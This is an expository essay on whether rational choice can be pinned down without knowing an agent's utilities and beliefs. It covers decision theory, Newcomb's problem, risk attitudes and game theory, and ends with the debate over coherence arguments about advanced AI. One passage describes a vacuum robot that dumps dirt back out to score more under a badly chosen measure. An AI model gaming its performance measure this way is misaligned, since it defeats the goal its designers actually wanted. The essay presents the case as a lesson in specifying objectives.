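# Can Rational Behaviour Be Specified Apart from What an Agent Wants and Knows?

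## What does it mean to call an action rational?

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, an action counts as rational when it serves the agent's ends as well as possible, given what the agent knows. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality, because the standard applies to the choice of means and not to the ends. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (2005) counts a person's behaviour as rational if it is in that person's best interests, given that person's information.

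The economist's definition of "rational" is more permissive than the everyday one. Aumann applied it to war and concluded that going to war can be rational. In an interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he repeated a former student's example of someone who spits when a black cat crosses the road. Most people would call that irrational, but under the economist's definition, a rational person who believes that spitting wards off bad luck has to spit.

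A utility function represents what an agent wants by assigning numbers to outcomes according to which it prefers and how strongly. Information, the term for what an agent knows, is what it has observed or been told that bears on the state of the world. The man with the black cat has presumably never observed that spitting works, so it is simpler to say that he already held an odd belief. Decision theorists write beliefs as probabilities. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking in some piece of information, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards.

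According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it chooses. The view has critics, and it has obvious difficulty with agents that have too little time to compute the best option. If the view is right, how much can an observer conclude from knowing that an agent is rational, without knowing what it wants or believes?

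### Four things that rationality depends on

Engineers need a definition precise enough to build from. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) say that what is rational at a given moment depends on four things: the performance measure that defines success, the agent's prior knowledge of its environment, the actions it can perform, and everything it has perceived so far. For every possible history of perceptions, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score on the performance measure.

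The standard example in the 2010 edition of *Intelligent Agents* is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The machine senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right or suck up dirt. Its whole program is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. Suppose the machine scores one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, clean squares stay clean, and the machine starts out knowing the layout but not where the dirt is. No other program has a higher expected score, so this one is rational.

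A second measure deducts a point for every move, while the program and room stay the same. Once both squares are clean, the machine keeps moving between them, earning two points a step and losing one. A machine that stopped would keep both points, so the program is irrational under this measure. A change in the facts about dirt can reverse the verdict again. Teaching slides from the University of Washington describe the program as rational if movement is free or if new dirt arrives often.

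The measure doesn't have to be sensible either. If the score is the amount of dirt collected in a shift, the best program cleans the floor, tips the dirt back out and collects it again. A machine that does this is rational by the definition, and the fault lies with whoever chose the measure. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score the state of the world they want, not the behaviour they think will bring it about.

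The agent's perceptions matter because rationality concerns expected success, and an agent can form expectations only from the information it has. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls from an airliner. The crossing was still rational. This does not excuse avoidable ignorance. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking has not perceived any lorry, but a rational agent would have looked first, because looking was an available action that would have improved the expected result.

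A performance measure is a standard that someone outside the agent imposes, whereas a utility function represents the agent's own preferences. The difference is unimportant for most of what follows, since either one provides a ranking of outcomes for judging an act.

### The umbrella

A person about to leave the house can carry an umbrella or leave it at home. These two options make up the menu. For agent A, carrying the umbrella has a utility of −2 whatever the weather, getting wet has a utility of −10, and a dry walk with free hands has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities. If A's probability of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of −10*p*, while carrying it has an expected utility of −2. So A does better to carry the umbrella whenever *p* is greater than 0.2.

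Agent B minds the rain less. Getting wet lowers B's utility by only 2.5, and carrying an umbrella still lowers it by 2, so B's threshold is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8.

Suppose A and B both put the chance of rain at 0.3. For A, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 3 and carrying it has a loss of 2, so A carries it. For B, leaving it has an expected loss of only 0.75, so B leaves it. Both are rational, even though they act differently on the same belief about the weather.

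Then A reads a forecast of "dry". Suppose the forecaster predicts "dry" before 81 per cent of dry days and 21 per cent of rainy ones. Of 1,000 days like this one, 300 are rainy and 700 are dry. The forecast is "dry" for 63 of the rainy days and 567 of the dry ones. It therefore rains on 63 of the 630 days with a "dry" forecast, so A's probability of rain drops from a prior of 0.3 to a posterior of 0.1. The expected loss from leaving the umbrella is now 1, so A leaves it too, although A's preferences have not changed. A will get soaked on one in ten such days, but the decision will still have been rational, as the pedestrian's was in the cargo door example.

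It often helps to judge an agent's whole policy instead of a single act. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. With two possible forecasts and two acts, there are four policies, and we can calculate the average daily cost of each from the numbers above.

| Policy | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on "wet", leave on "dry" | 1.37 | 0.90 |
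| Always carry | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Never carry | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Carry on "dry", leave on "wet" | 3.63 | 1.85 |

A should follow the forecast. B should never carry an umbrella, because even after a "wet" forecast the chance of rain is only 0.64, below B's threshold. The forecast is worth up to 0.63 a day to A (2.00 minus 1.37) and nothing to B. So preferences also determine which information is worth having.

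David Poole and Alan Mackworth use a similar example in *Sequential Decisions* (2023), a section of another AI textbook. Their prior for rain is also 0.3, but their forecast can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, which makes eight policies possible. They assign a utility of 100 to a dry day without the umbrella, 70 to a rainy day with it, 20 to a dry day with it and 0 to a rainy day without it. The best policy is to carry the umbrella only after a "rainy" forecast, which has an expected utility of 77. Their figures imply a chance of rain of about 0.35 after a "cloudy" forecast and 0.72 after a "rainy" one. With these chances of rain, A would also carry the umbrella after a "cloudy" forecast, and B would still never carry it.

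### What the representation theorems show

People don't consult a table of costs before going out, so numbers like 2 and 10 must come from somewhere else. The usual explanation is that they can be derived from an agent's preferences, using two mathematical results called representation theorems. Blume and Easley (2007) outline both in *Rationality*.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved their utility theorem in the 1940s for agents who face known probabilities. The agent compares lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. If its preferences over lotteries are consistent in certain ways, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. *Preferences and Utility*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives a version with six conditions. One is transitivity, which requires an agent that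 likes outcome A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, to like A at least as much as C. People disagree about whether every rational agent must meet all such conditions.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, we find the lottery between the best and worst that the agent considers exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. For A, the best outcome is a dry walk with free hands and the worst is a soaking. A is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a lottery with a 0.2 chance of a soaking, so carrying has a utility of 0.8. For B, the matching lottery has a 0.8 chance of a soaking, so carrying has a utility of 0.2. These utilities put the original figures for how bad each outcome is on a new scale, and the chances of a soaking, 0.2 and 0.8,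 are the same thresholds as before. Utilities of this kind summarise which gambles the agent would accept.

Economists call a choice with known probabilities a choice under risk, and a choice without them, such as one that depends on the weather, a choice under uncertainty. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* uses this distinction to separate the theory for risk from the theory for uncertainty. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers uncertainty. Savage defines an act as an assignment of an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, leaving the umbrella at home leads to a soaking if it rains and a pleasant walk if it does not. If an agent's preferences between acts meet Savage's conditions, there is a utility function and a set of probabilities such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs,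 so both beliefs and utilities are derived from preferences.

The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* points out that the agent need not calculate anything or even have the concept of expected utility; it only has to choose as if it were maximising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that the probabilities and utilities Savage's theorem delivers may not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, though it treats the hypothesis that they are as the best explanation of the agent's preferences.

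The theorems also don't specify what an agent should want. *Preferences and Utility* describes Chris, who has 29 dollars and badly wants a toy that costs 30. Chris would risk 9 dollars to win 1 on the toss of a fair coin. The bet loses 4 dollars on average, but it is rational for Chris because one more dollar buys the toy and the 9 dollars are of little use otherwise.

Blume and Easley distinguish two ways in which economists understand rationality. Some treat it only as consistency of choice. Preferences then just redescribe the choices already on record, and Blume and Easley conclude that consistency on some menus gives an observer no grounds for inferring the choice from a new one. A year's record of A's umbrella habits would give no indication of whether A would take a taxi. Blume and Easley think most working economists in practice treat beliefs and desires as real states of mind that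 lead to action, as people do when they explain one another's everyday behaviour. This makes prediction possible, but it requires the observer to know something about those states of mind.

### Predicting behaviour without the mechanism

The computer scientist Allen Newell turned this everyday habit into a claim about machines in a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to the symbols of a program. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed adding a knowledge level above these, where a system consists of goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. Its single law is that an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. An observer who knows the agent's goals and knowledge can therefore work out what it will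 do without modelling its internal processing. Similarly, someone can say that a friend will fix the car, because the friend knows about cars, without having a theory of the friend's brain.

Newell did not think the method always works. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. A tiger waits behind one, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which. She wants to save him but does not want to lose him, and even a complete account of her knowledge and these goals does not determine which door she will signal. Newell therefore called the knowledge level radically incomplete. A theorist could assign the princess preferences that decide every case. Newell considered this and rejected it because such preferences would specify her actions directly, and her knowledge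 would no longer connect her actions to her goals.

In Newell's scheme, the observer supplies the agent's goals and knowledge. Goals are fairly stable, and people can often say what theirs are. The agent's knowledge is mostly about surroundings that the observer can also inspect. Given a set of available acts, a utility function and a set of probabilities, the best act is the one with the highest expected utility, though several may tie. An observer who does not know the utility function can only ask which acts would be best under at least one possible utility function, and the same goes for unknown probabilities. When both are unknown, the test for any policy is whether it is optimal under some combination of utility function and probabilities. If every policy passes, an observer who knows only that the agent is rational cannot rule out any of them.

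## Do utility and information together settle what is rational?

The person with the umbrella had an easy problem because there was only one forecast to read, nobody else's choice mattered, and the calculation took no time. We also assumed that maximising expected utility was the right rule and that there was only one way to calculate it. In harder cases, two agents can share a utility function and all their information and still act differently, and people disagree about which of them, if either, is irrational.

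### Which information counts

In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a case from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Floodwater is rising towards ten miners. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and the miner lowest down drowns.

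| Act | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the rescuers think the two shafts equally likely. Blocking either one has an expected loss of five lives and blocking neither has a loss of one, so they ought to block neither, relative to their evidence. Relative to the facts, they ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. The rescuers know for certain that blocking neither is not the best act given the facts, yet it still seems to be what they should do.

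Kolodny and MacFarlane think the fact-relative answer is useless to someone deciding what to do. A driver approaching a blind junction on a country road can be nearly sure that no car is coming. If none is, the best act given the facts is to speed through, but no sensible driver would do so. The facts only rank the options from best to worst, and the driver also needs to know how much worse a collision is than a short delay. If the hazard were a puddle, the ranking would be the same, but speeding through might be fine.

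The evidence-relative answer has trouble explaining advice. Someone who saw the miners go into shaft A will tell the rescuers that they ought to block A, contradicting them despite knowing that their evidence favours blocking neither shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane also imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow, and whose advice fits neither the rescuers' evidence nor the full facts. There seem to be as many answers as bodies of information. Kolodny and MacFarlane propose giving up the basic rule of logic that "if P then Q" and P together always imply Q. Charlow objects that this leaves the puzzle unexplained, and that a real solution has to rethink how information affects the ranking of acts.

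The choice is simpler when the aim is to predict what the rescuers will do. They can act only on the information they have, so advice makes a difference once they have heard and believed it. They can also seek more information. Suppose they can send someone down to look, with a 5 per cent chance that the delay drowns all ten miners. Looking has an expected loss of 0.5 lives, so they should look. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 2 lives, and they should leave both shafts open without looking first.

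Even with the information fixed, the answer depends on a rule for choosing. If the rescuers are 95 per cent sure that the miners are in A, blocking A has an expected loss of 0.5 miners, while blocking neither has a certain loss of one. But a rescuer whose rule is to minimise the worst possible loss will still block neither. Carr, in *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory*, complains that linguists and philosophers who explain what "ought" means in such cases inadvertently build a controversial decision rule into its meaning.

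### Newcomb's problem

The best-known dispute about decision rules concerns Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. We can treat utility as proportional to money.

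An evidential decision theorist works out how much money the agent can expect given each choice. If the agent takes one box, the opaque box is 99 per cent likely to be full, so the expected sum is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If the agent takes both, the expected sum is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates. So the agent should take one box. According to Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), this kind of calculation favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

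A causal decision theorist judges a choice by what it will cause. The opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let *q* be the agent's probability that it is full. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000*q*, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*.

Both theorists accept the payoffs and the 99 per cent figure. They disagree about whether to calculate expected utility with the probability that the box is full given the act or the probability that it is full regardless of the act. The usual definition does not specify which to use.

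The umbrella example shows why the distinction rarely comes up. When A follows the forecast, it rains on 64 per cent of the days A carries an umbrella and on 10 per cent of the days A doesn't. It would be absurd for A to leave the umbrella at home to make dry weather more likely. An evidential theorist can avoid this because A has already read the forecast, so the choice about the umbrella is no further evidence about the weather. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has seen nothing equivalent to the forecast, and Neal holds that this must be true of any genuine version. In one story from the literature, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Neal points out that she knows what such students nearly always choose, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty, and the story is no longer Newcomb's problem.

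The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. They can agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor should first cultivate a disposition to take one box, since that causes a favourable prediction. But they still hold that taking both is rational once the boxes are full. On this view, the best policy to adopt in advance includes an act that is irrational when the time comes, even though the agent's wants never change.

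Yudkowsky and Soares propose another rule: an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so its prediction matches the agent's choice, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. The agent therefore takes one box. The rule differs from evidential reasoning in the smoking lesion, an imaginary case where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An evidential theorist who applies the simple formula refuses to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. A causal theorist smokes. So does an agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, because the lesion contains no model of anybody's decision.

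Neal defends taking both boxes, and blames the lack of agreement after 57 years on people's failure to picture the problem concretely. A realistic predictor might sort participants into groups and predict whatever each group usually does, and Neal thinks that leaving $1,000 behind would then clearly gain nothing. A nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate each participant's thoughts. Participants then couldn't tell whether they were the simulated person, whose choice determines what goes into the box, so Neal argues that causal reasoning would favour taking one box. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 31 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one box, and more preferred two.

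### Attitudes to risk

Some philosophers doubt that expected utility is the right thing to maximise, even when nobody is predicting the agent's choice. Lara Buchak argues that rational choice depends on attitudes to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities. She calls her theory risk-weighted expected utility (*Precis of Risk and Rationality*, 2017). Under it, an agent may give extra weight to an act's worst possible outcome, and two agents with the same utilities and probabilities may rationally weight that outcome differently.

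For an act with two possible outcomes, the calculation adds the utility of the worse outcome to the possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting that improvement. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious. Suppose agents A and C have the same utilities and both put the chance of rain at 0.15, but A uses the first function and C uses the second. For both, carrying the umbrella is worth −2. For A, leaving it is worth −1.5, so A leaves it. For C, leaving it is worth −10 + 0.85² × 10, or about −2.8, so C carries it.

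C starts carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain passes about 0.106, whereas A's threshold is 0.2. An observer who assumed that C maximises expected utility would conclude that a soaking has a disutility of about 19 for C, when the true figure is 10, and could not detect the mistake from C's umbrella habits.

Other choices can show it, such as a pair that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, now usually stated in dollars. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities to sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.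 If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first maximises it only if 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second only if it is less. With the squared function, and utilities of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the options these people take are the best in both choices.

Defenders of expected utility can say that these people care about more than money. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than winning nothing in a long-shot lottery, so the two outcomes have different utilities. This keeps the expected utility rule by moving the attitude to risk into the utility function. Buchak keeps that attitude separate. *Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says her representation theorem derives a risk function, probabilities and utilities from preferences. The disagreement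 is partly about how to represent attitudes to risk, but it also matters in practice, because someone who distinguishes A from C by their utilities alone will sometimes predict the wrong choice.

### Other people's choices

In a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's, two hunters must decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The numbers here are utilities, with the first hunter's listed first.

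| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the payoffs and both hunters' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. A hunter does best to go for the stag if the chance that the other will do the same is above 0.75, and otherwise should take the hare. Nothing in the common knowledge determines that chance. The first hunter may expect the second to take the hare, believing that the second expects the first to take the hare, and this chain of expectations can continue forever without either hunter thinking that anyone has made a mistake. Expectations of hunting the stag can support each other in the same way. One hunter may even go for the stag alone while the other catches a hare, in which case the stag hunter was wrong about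 the other but chose rationally given that belief.

In separate papers in 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce worked out which choices survive this sort of reasoning. Economists call them rationalisable. The procedure starts with every available strategy and deletes any that is not a best response to some belief about what the others will do. It then repeats the deletion, allowing only beliefs that the others will play strategies that remain.

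Suppose each hunter has two more options. Staying at home has a utility of 1 whatever the other does, and going out to borrow the other's dog has a utility of 5 if the other is at home and 0 if not. Staying at home is never best, since a hare is always worth 3, so it is eliminated in the first round. Borrowing the dog survives that round because it is best if the other stays at home. But a hunter who knows that the other is rational no longer expects the other to be at home, so borrowing the dog is eliminated in the second round. Hunting stag and hunting hare both survive every round.

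Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, proved that common knowledge of rationality restricts players to strategies that survive repeated deletion. They also proved that it rules out none of the surviving strategies, since each is optimal under some beliefs consistent with common knowledge of rationality. In games with three or more players, Bernheim and Pearce's definition can exclude a little more, because it also requires players to believe that the others choose independently of one another.

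Economists met this difficulty in the nineteenth century, when Cournot noticed that if a few firms supply a market, the most profitable output for each depends on what the others produce. He got an answer by assuming that every firm treats its rivals' current output as fixed. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, calls this problem the permanent scandal of economic theory, because every proposed solution adds an assumption about how the firms decide.

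### Limited time to think

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, thought that the two disciplines meant different things by "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals within the limits of the situation. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. In Simon's example, someone wants the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. The prices and nutritional contents of the available foods determine the answer, regardless of who is choosing. An economist can stop at that answer, but a psychologist wants to know how a person would find it.

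Checking every option to find the best one sometimes takes too long. A salesman planning a round trip of 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need nearly two years. Better algorithms handle a trip of this size easily, and the search for such algorithms is what Simon means by the study of procedural rationality. Simon also reports that strong chess players seldom consider as many as 100 continuations before a move, and that they stop when they find one that is good enough. Two players with the same goal and the same view of the board can therefore choose different moves if they search differently.

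Simon did not give a general standard for judging such agents. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, offer one for machines. A perfectly rational agent would follow the best possible rule for turning perceptions into actions, but usually no program can carry out that rule on a real computer in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would run out of time before it found the best move. Having the program first choose the best way to think doesn't help much, because that choice also takes time. Russell and Subramanian instead call an agent bounded-optimal if, of all the programs its machine can run, it has the one with the highest expected utility across the situations the machine may face.

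One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters and has to route each one before the next arrives. In their figures, one decision procedure takes 5 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.5, and another takes 7 seconds and gives one of quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a 10-second period, and a machine with no answer by then scores nothing. The shorter procedure finishes in time half the time, so its expected score is 0.25, while the longer one's is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the machine ran twice as fast, the longer procedure would be better, with an expected score of 0.455 against 0.375. The task, the scoring and the information about deadlines are the same in both calculations.

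### Are these just more inputs?

A defender of the standard account can answer that all these gaps disappear once we specify more about the agent. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) does this for decision rules, using one variable for the agent's beliefs about how the world works and another for the decision theory the agent follows. We could also add Buchak's risk function or Russell and Subramanian's machine to the description of the agent. The description would be longer, but an act would still be rational relative to the agent.

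The miners case and the stag hunt require no input beyond utility and information. The rescuers' information is what they know when they choose. A hunter's probability that the other will go for the stag is an ordinary belief, and it determines the best choice except at the exact threshold where both options have equal expected utility. Whether rationality requires a particular probability is part of a wider dispute about priors.

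Computing power also fits fairly well, because a machine's speed limits what it can do, much as a menu does. Simon had a reservation about treating it this way. One can add a penalty for thinking to the problem and calculate when to stop, but Simon thought the task had still changed from describing the best solution to finding a workable procedure for reaching a reasonable one. Russell and Subramanian avoid part of this difficulty by making the designer responsible for the optimisation. The utility function and probabilities in their definition belong to the designer, and the program need not represent either. Their definition therefore gives a standard for judging a machine but doesn't imply that the machine has goals and beliefs of its own.

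Rational people can reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk, as they do in their tastes. It is harder to say the same of decision rules. Nobody thinks B is making a mistake by not minding the rain, but Neal thinks someone who takes one box from a realistic predictor is making a mistake, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the same of someone who takes two. If a decision rule were just another personal input, they would have nothing to disagree about.

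There would also be no limit on which rules to allow. Yudkowsky and Soares mention, as an absurd example, a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. "Carry" comes before "leave", so a person who followed this rule would carry an umbrella every day of a drought. That behaviour is rational relative to the rule, and any other act is rational relative to some rule. The standard account therefore needs at least part of the decision rule to hold for every agent, whether or not the agent accepts it.

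Evidential and causal reasoning agree in most everyday decisions, so an observer can assume that an agent maximises expected utility without taking sides over Newcomb's problem. But caution and slow thinking are much more common than reliable predictors like the one in that problem. An observer who ignores an agent's caution or slow thinking may attribute a choice to the agent's tastes when it was due to an attitude to risk or a lack of time.

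## If both are unknown, does rationality rule anything out?

Someone who hears a forecast of "wet" or "dry" can choose among four policies for carrying an umbrella. Following the forecast is best for agent A, and never carrying an umbrella is best for agent B. Someone who hardly notices an umbrella's weight will always carry one. Carrying it on "dry" and leaving it at home on "wet" suits someone who thinks the forecaster is usually wrong, or someone who likes getting wet and uses the umbrella for shade. An observer who knows neither the person's tastes nor their beliefs can't rule out any of the four.

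Suppose an observer records each day, for years, whether somebody took an umbrella and whether it rained. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, proved that even an endless record of this kind is consistent with maximising expected utility. For any sequence of acts and weather, some combination of utility function, prior and discount factor makes those acts optimal. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to tomorrow's utility relative to today's.

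### Reading the beliefs off the acts

Zambrano also uses an umbrella as his example. The person gets a utility of 1 on any day when they carry the umbrella in rain or leave it behind in sunshine, and 0 on any other day. This utility function is ordinary and stays the same throughout.

The observer then explains each act in the record by choosing a belief for that day that fits it. If the person carried the umbrella on Monday, the observer supposes that they put the chance of rain at 3/4 that morning, which gives carrying it an expected utility of 3/4 and leaving it an expected utility of 1/4. If they left it at home on Tuesday, the observer supposes that they put the chance of rain at 1/4 that morning, which makes leaving it the better act.

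A rational agent should also start with a single prior and update it as evidence comes in, but any list of made-up daily beliefs fits some such prior. Suppose the person carried the umbrella on Monday, left it on Tuesday and carried it on Wednesday. The observer needs chances of rain of 3/4, 1/4 and 3/4, and gets a prior over the three days' weather by multiplying the daily chances together.

| | Rain Tuesday, rain Wednesday | Rain Tuesday, dry Wednesday | Dry Tuesday, rain Wednesday | Dry Tuesday, dry Wednesday |
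|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain Monday | 9/64 | 3/64 | 27/64 | 9/64 |
| Dry Monday | 3/64 | 1/64 | 9/64 | 3/64 |

The eight probabilities add up to 1. If it rains on Monday, the person is left with the top row, which totals 48/64. Rain on both days has probability 12/64, so the posterior for rain on Tuesday is 12/48, or 1/4. If Monday is dry, the posterior is 4/16, or again 1/4. Correct updating therefore leads to the belief the observer needed, whatever happened on Monday. A standard theorem of Kolmogorov's extends tables like this one to a single prior over endless sequences of weather.

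The actual weather doesn't constrain these beliefs because the person treats the days as independent, with chances fixed in advance, so yesterday's rain is no evidence about today. Every finite run of weather also has a prior probability above zero, so no run can contradict the prior outright. On this construction, someone who carries an umbrella through 100 dry days in a row still believes each morning that the chance of rain is 3/4, and concludes each evening that the less likely outcome occurred.

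Blume and Easley (1993), in *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning*, describe a learner with the same trouble. It watches a sequence of zeros and ones and believes that each digit is an independent draw with a known chance. It learns each digit as it appears, but its forecast of the next one never changes. They also prove a related theorem about repeated games and conclude that the hypothesis of Bayesian learning "has, by itself, little content".

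Zambrano's proof works for any discount factor below 1. The person's acts affect neither the weather nor what they learn about it, so they lose nothing by choosing each day's act separately. Zambrano requires the utility function to distinguish between two acts in at least one kind of weather, because an agent indifferent between all outcomes would maximise expected utility whatever it did. He also requires at least as many kinds of weather as acts. If the person could also take a taxi, the observer would need a third kind of weather, such as snow, to pair with it.

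### Undominated strategies in games

Economists who study games usually assume more than rationality. In a Bayesian game, each player has some private information, and a strategy specifies what the player will do given each possible state of that information. The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if each one is optimal given the other players' strategies and the prior probabilities of their private information. This is demanding because every player has to be right about the others' strategies.

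Rationality rules out very little if we don't know what an agent wants or knows. Ledyard (1986), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, asked what behaviour could be an equilibrium of some game and answered "almost anything". He proved that for any Bayesian game with positive priors, and any set of undominated strategies, one for each player, some increasing transformation of each player's utility function makes those strategies an equilibrium.

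A strategy is dominated if another strategy does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. An increasing transformation changes a player's utility numbers but keeps their order, so the player still ranks the outcomes the same way. The gaps between the numbers can change, however, and since those gaps determine which gambles the player will accept, the transformation can change the player's attitude to risk.

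Suppose, for example, that each hunter in the stag hunt goes for the stag after a good night's sleep and for the hare after a bad one. Sleep has no effect on their hunting. Neither knows how the other slept, and each thinks the other is equally likely to have slept well or badly. With the original utilities, the stag is worth 4 if the other hunter also goes for it and 0 if not, so its expected utility is 2. The hare is worth 3, so going for the stag after a good night is a mistake. Now lower the utility of a hare from 3 to 2. Each hunter still prefers a stag to a hare and a hare to nothing, but the two choices have the same expected utility. Neither hunter can gain by changing strategy, so the strategies are in equilibrium.

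Rationality still rules out dominated strategies. Going for the hare always beats staying at home, and no order-preserving transformation can change that. In the umbrella case, the dominated strategy is to carry the umbrella and never open it. In the rain, a person who does this gets as wet as if they had left it at home, and they have the burden of carrying it too. On a dry day, they carry it for nothing. Leaving it at home is better in both kinds of weather, so it is better whatever the chance of rain.

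But this argument relies on knowing how the person ranks the outcomes. Someone who carries a furled umbrella because it looks smart isn't making a mistake. Ledyard's observer knows the ranking and is uncertain only about how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another. Zambrano's observer doesn't know the ranking either, and so cannot tell which acts are dominated.

An observer who allows for caution can rule out even less. For example, a street trader can stock umbrellas, which earn £10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, ice cream, which earns £10 if it is dry and nothing otherwise, or newspapers, which earn £4 in any weather. A trader who maximises expected money never stocks newspapers, because the better of the other two always has an expected return of at least £5. But if the trader's utility is the square root of the money earned, and there is a 50% chance of rain, newspapers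 are the best choice, with a utility of 2 against an expected utility of about 1.6 for each of the others. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, proves a general result of this kind for games, that making the players more risk-averse always enlarges the set of rationalisable strategies.

Despite his theorem, Ledyard concludes in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* that equilibrium does have meaningful implications for behaviour, but only when combined with assumptions about utilities and priors.

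### Utility functions over whole histories

A much quicker way to rationalise behaviour needs no beliefs about the weather. The person carried the umbrella on Monday, left it on Tuesday and carried it on Wednesday. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history of the world in which they did exactly that, and 0 to every other history, they have done as well as they could. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes this construction and refers to a discussion of it by Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety.

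A similar utility function rationalises an entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. It returns 1 if the agent does what its policy specifies in each situation, and 0 otherwise, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. With this utility function, the creature wants at every moment to make exactly the twitch it makes, so it always succeeds.

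Shah used the construction to criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. Roughly, an agent is coherent if its choices meet conditions like those in the representation theorems. Shah pointed out that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that some behaviour, like twitching, isn't directed at any goal. So being able to model a system as maximising expected utility doesn't show that the system pursues goals. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that this is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also finds Shah broadly correct but treats the issue as more complex than he did.

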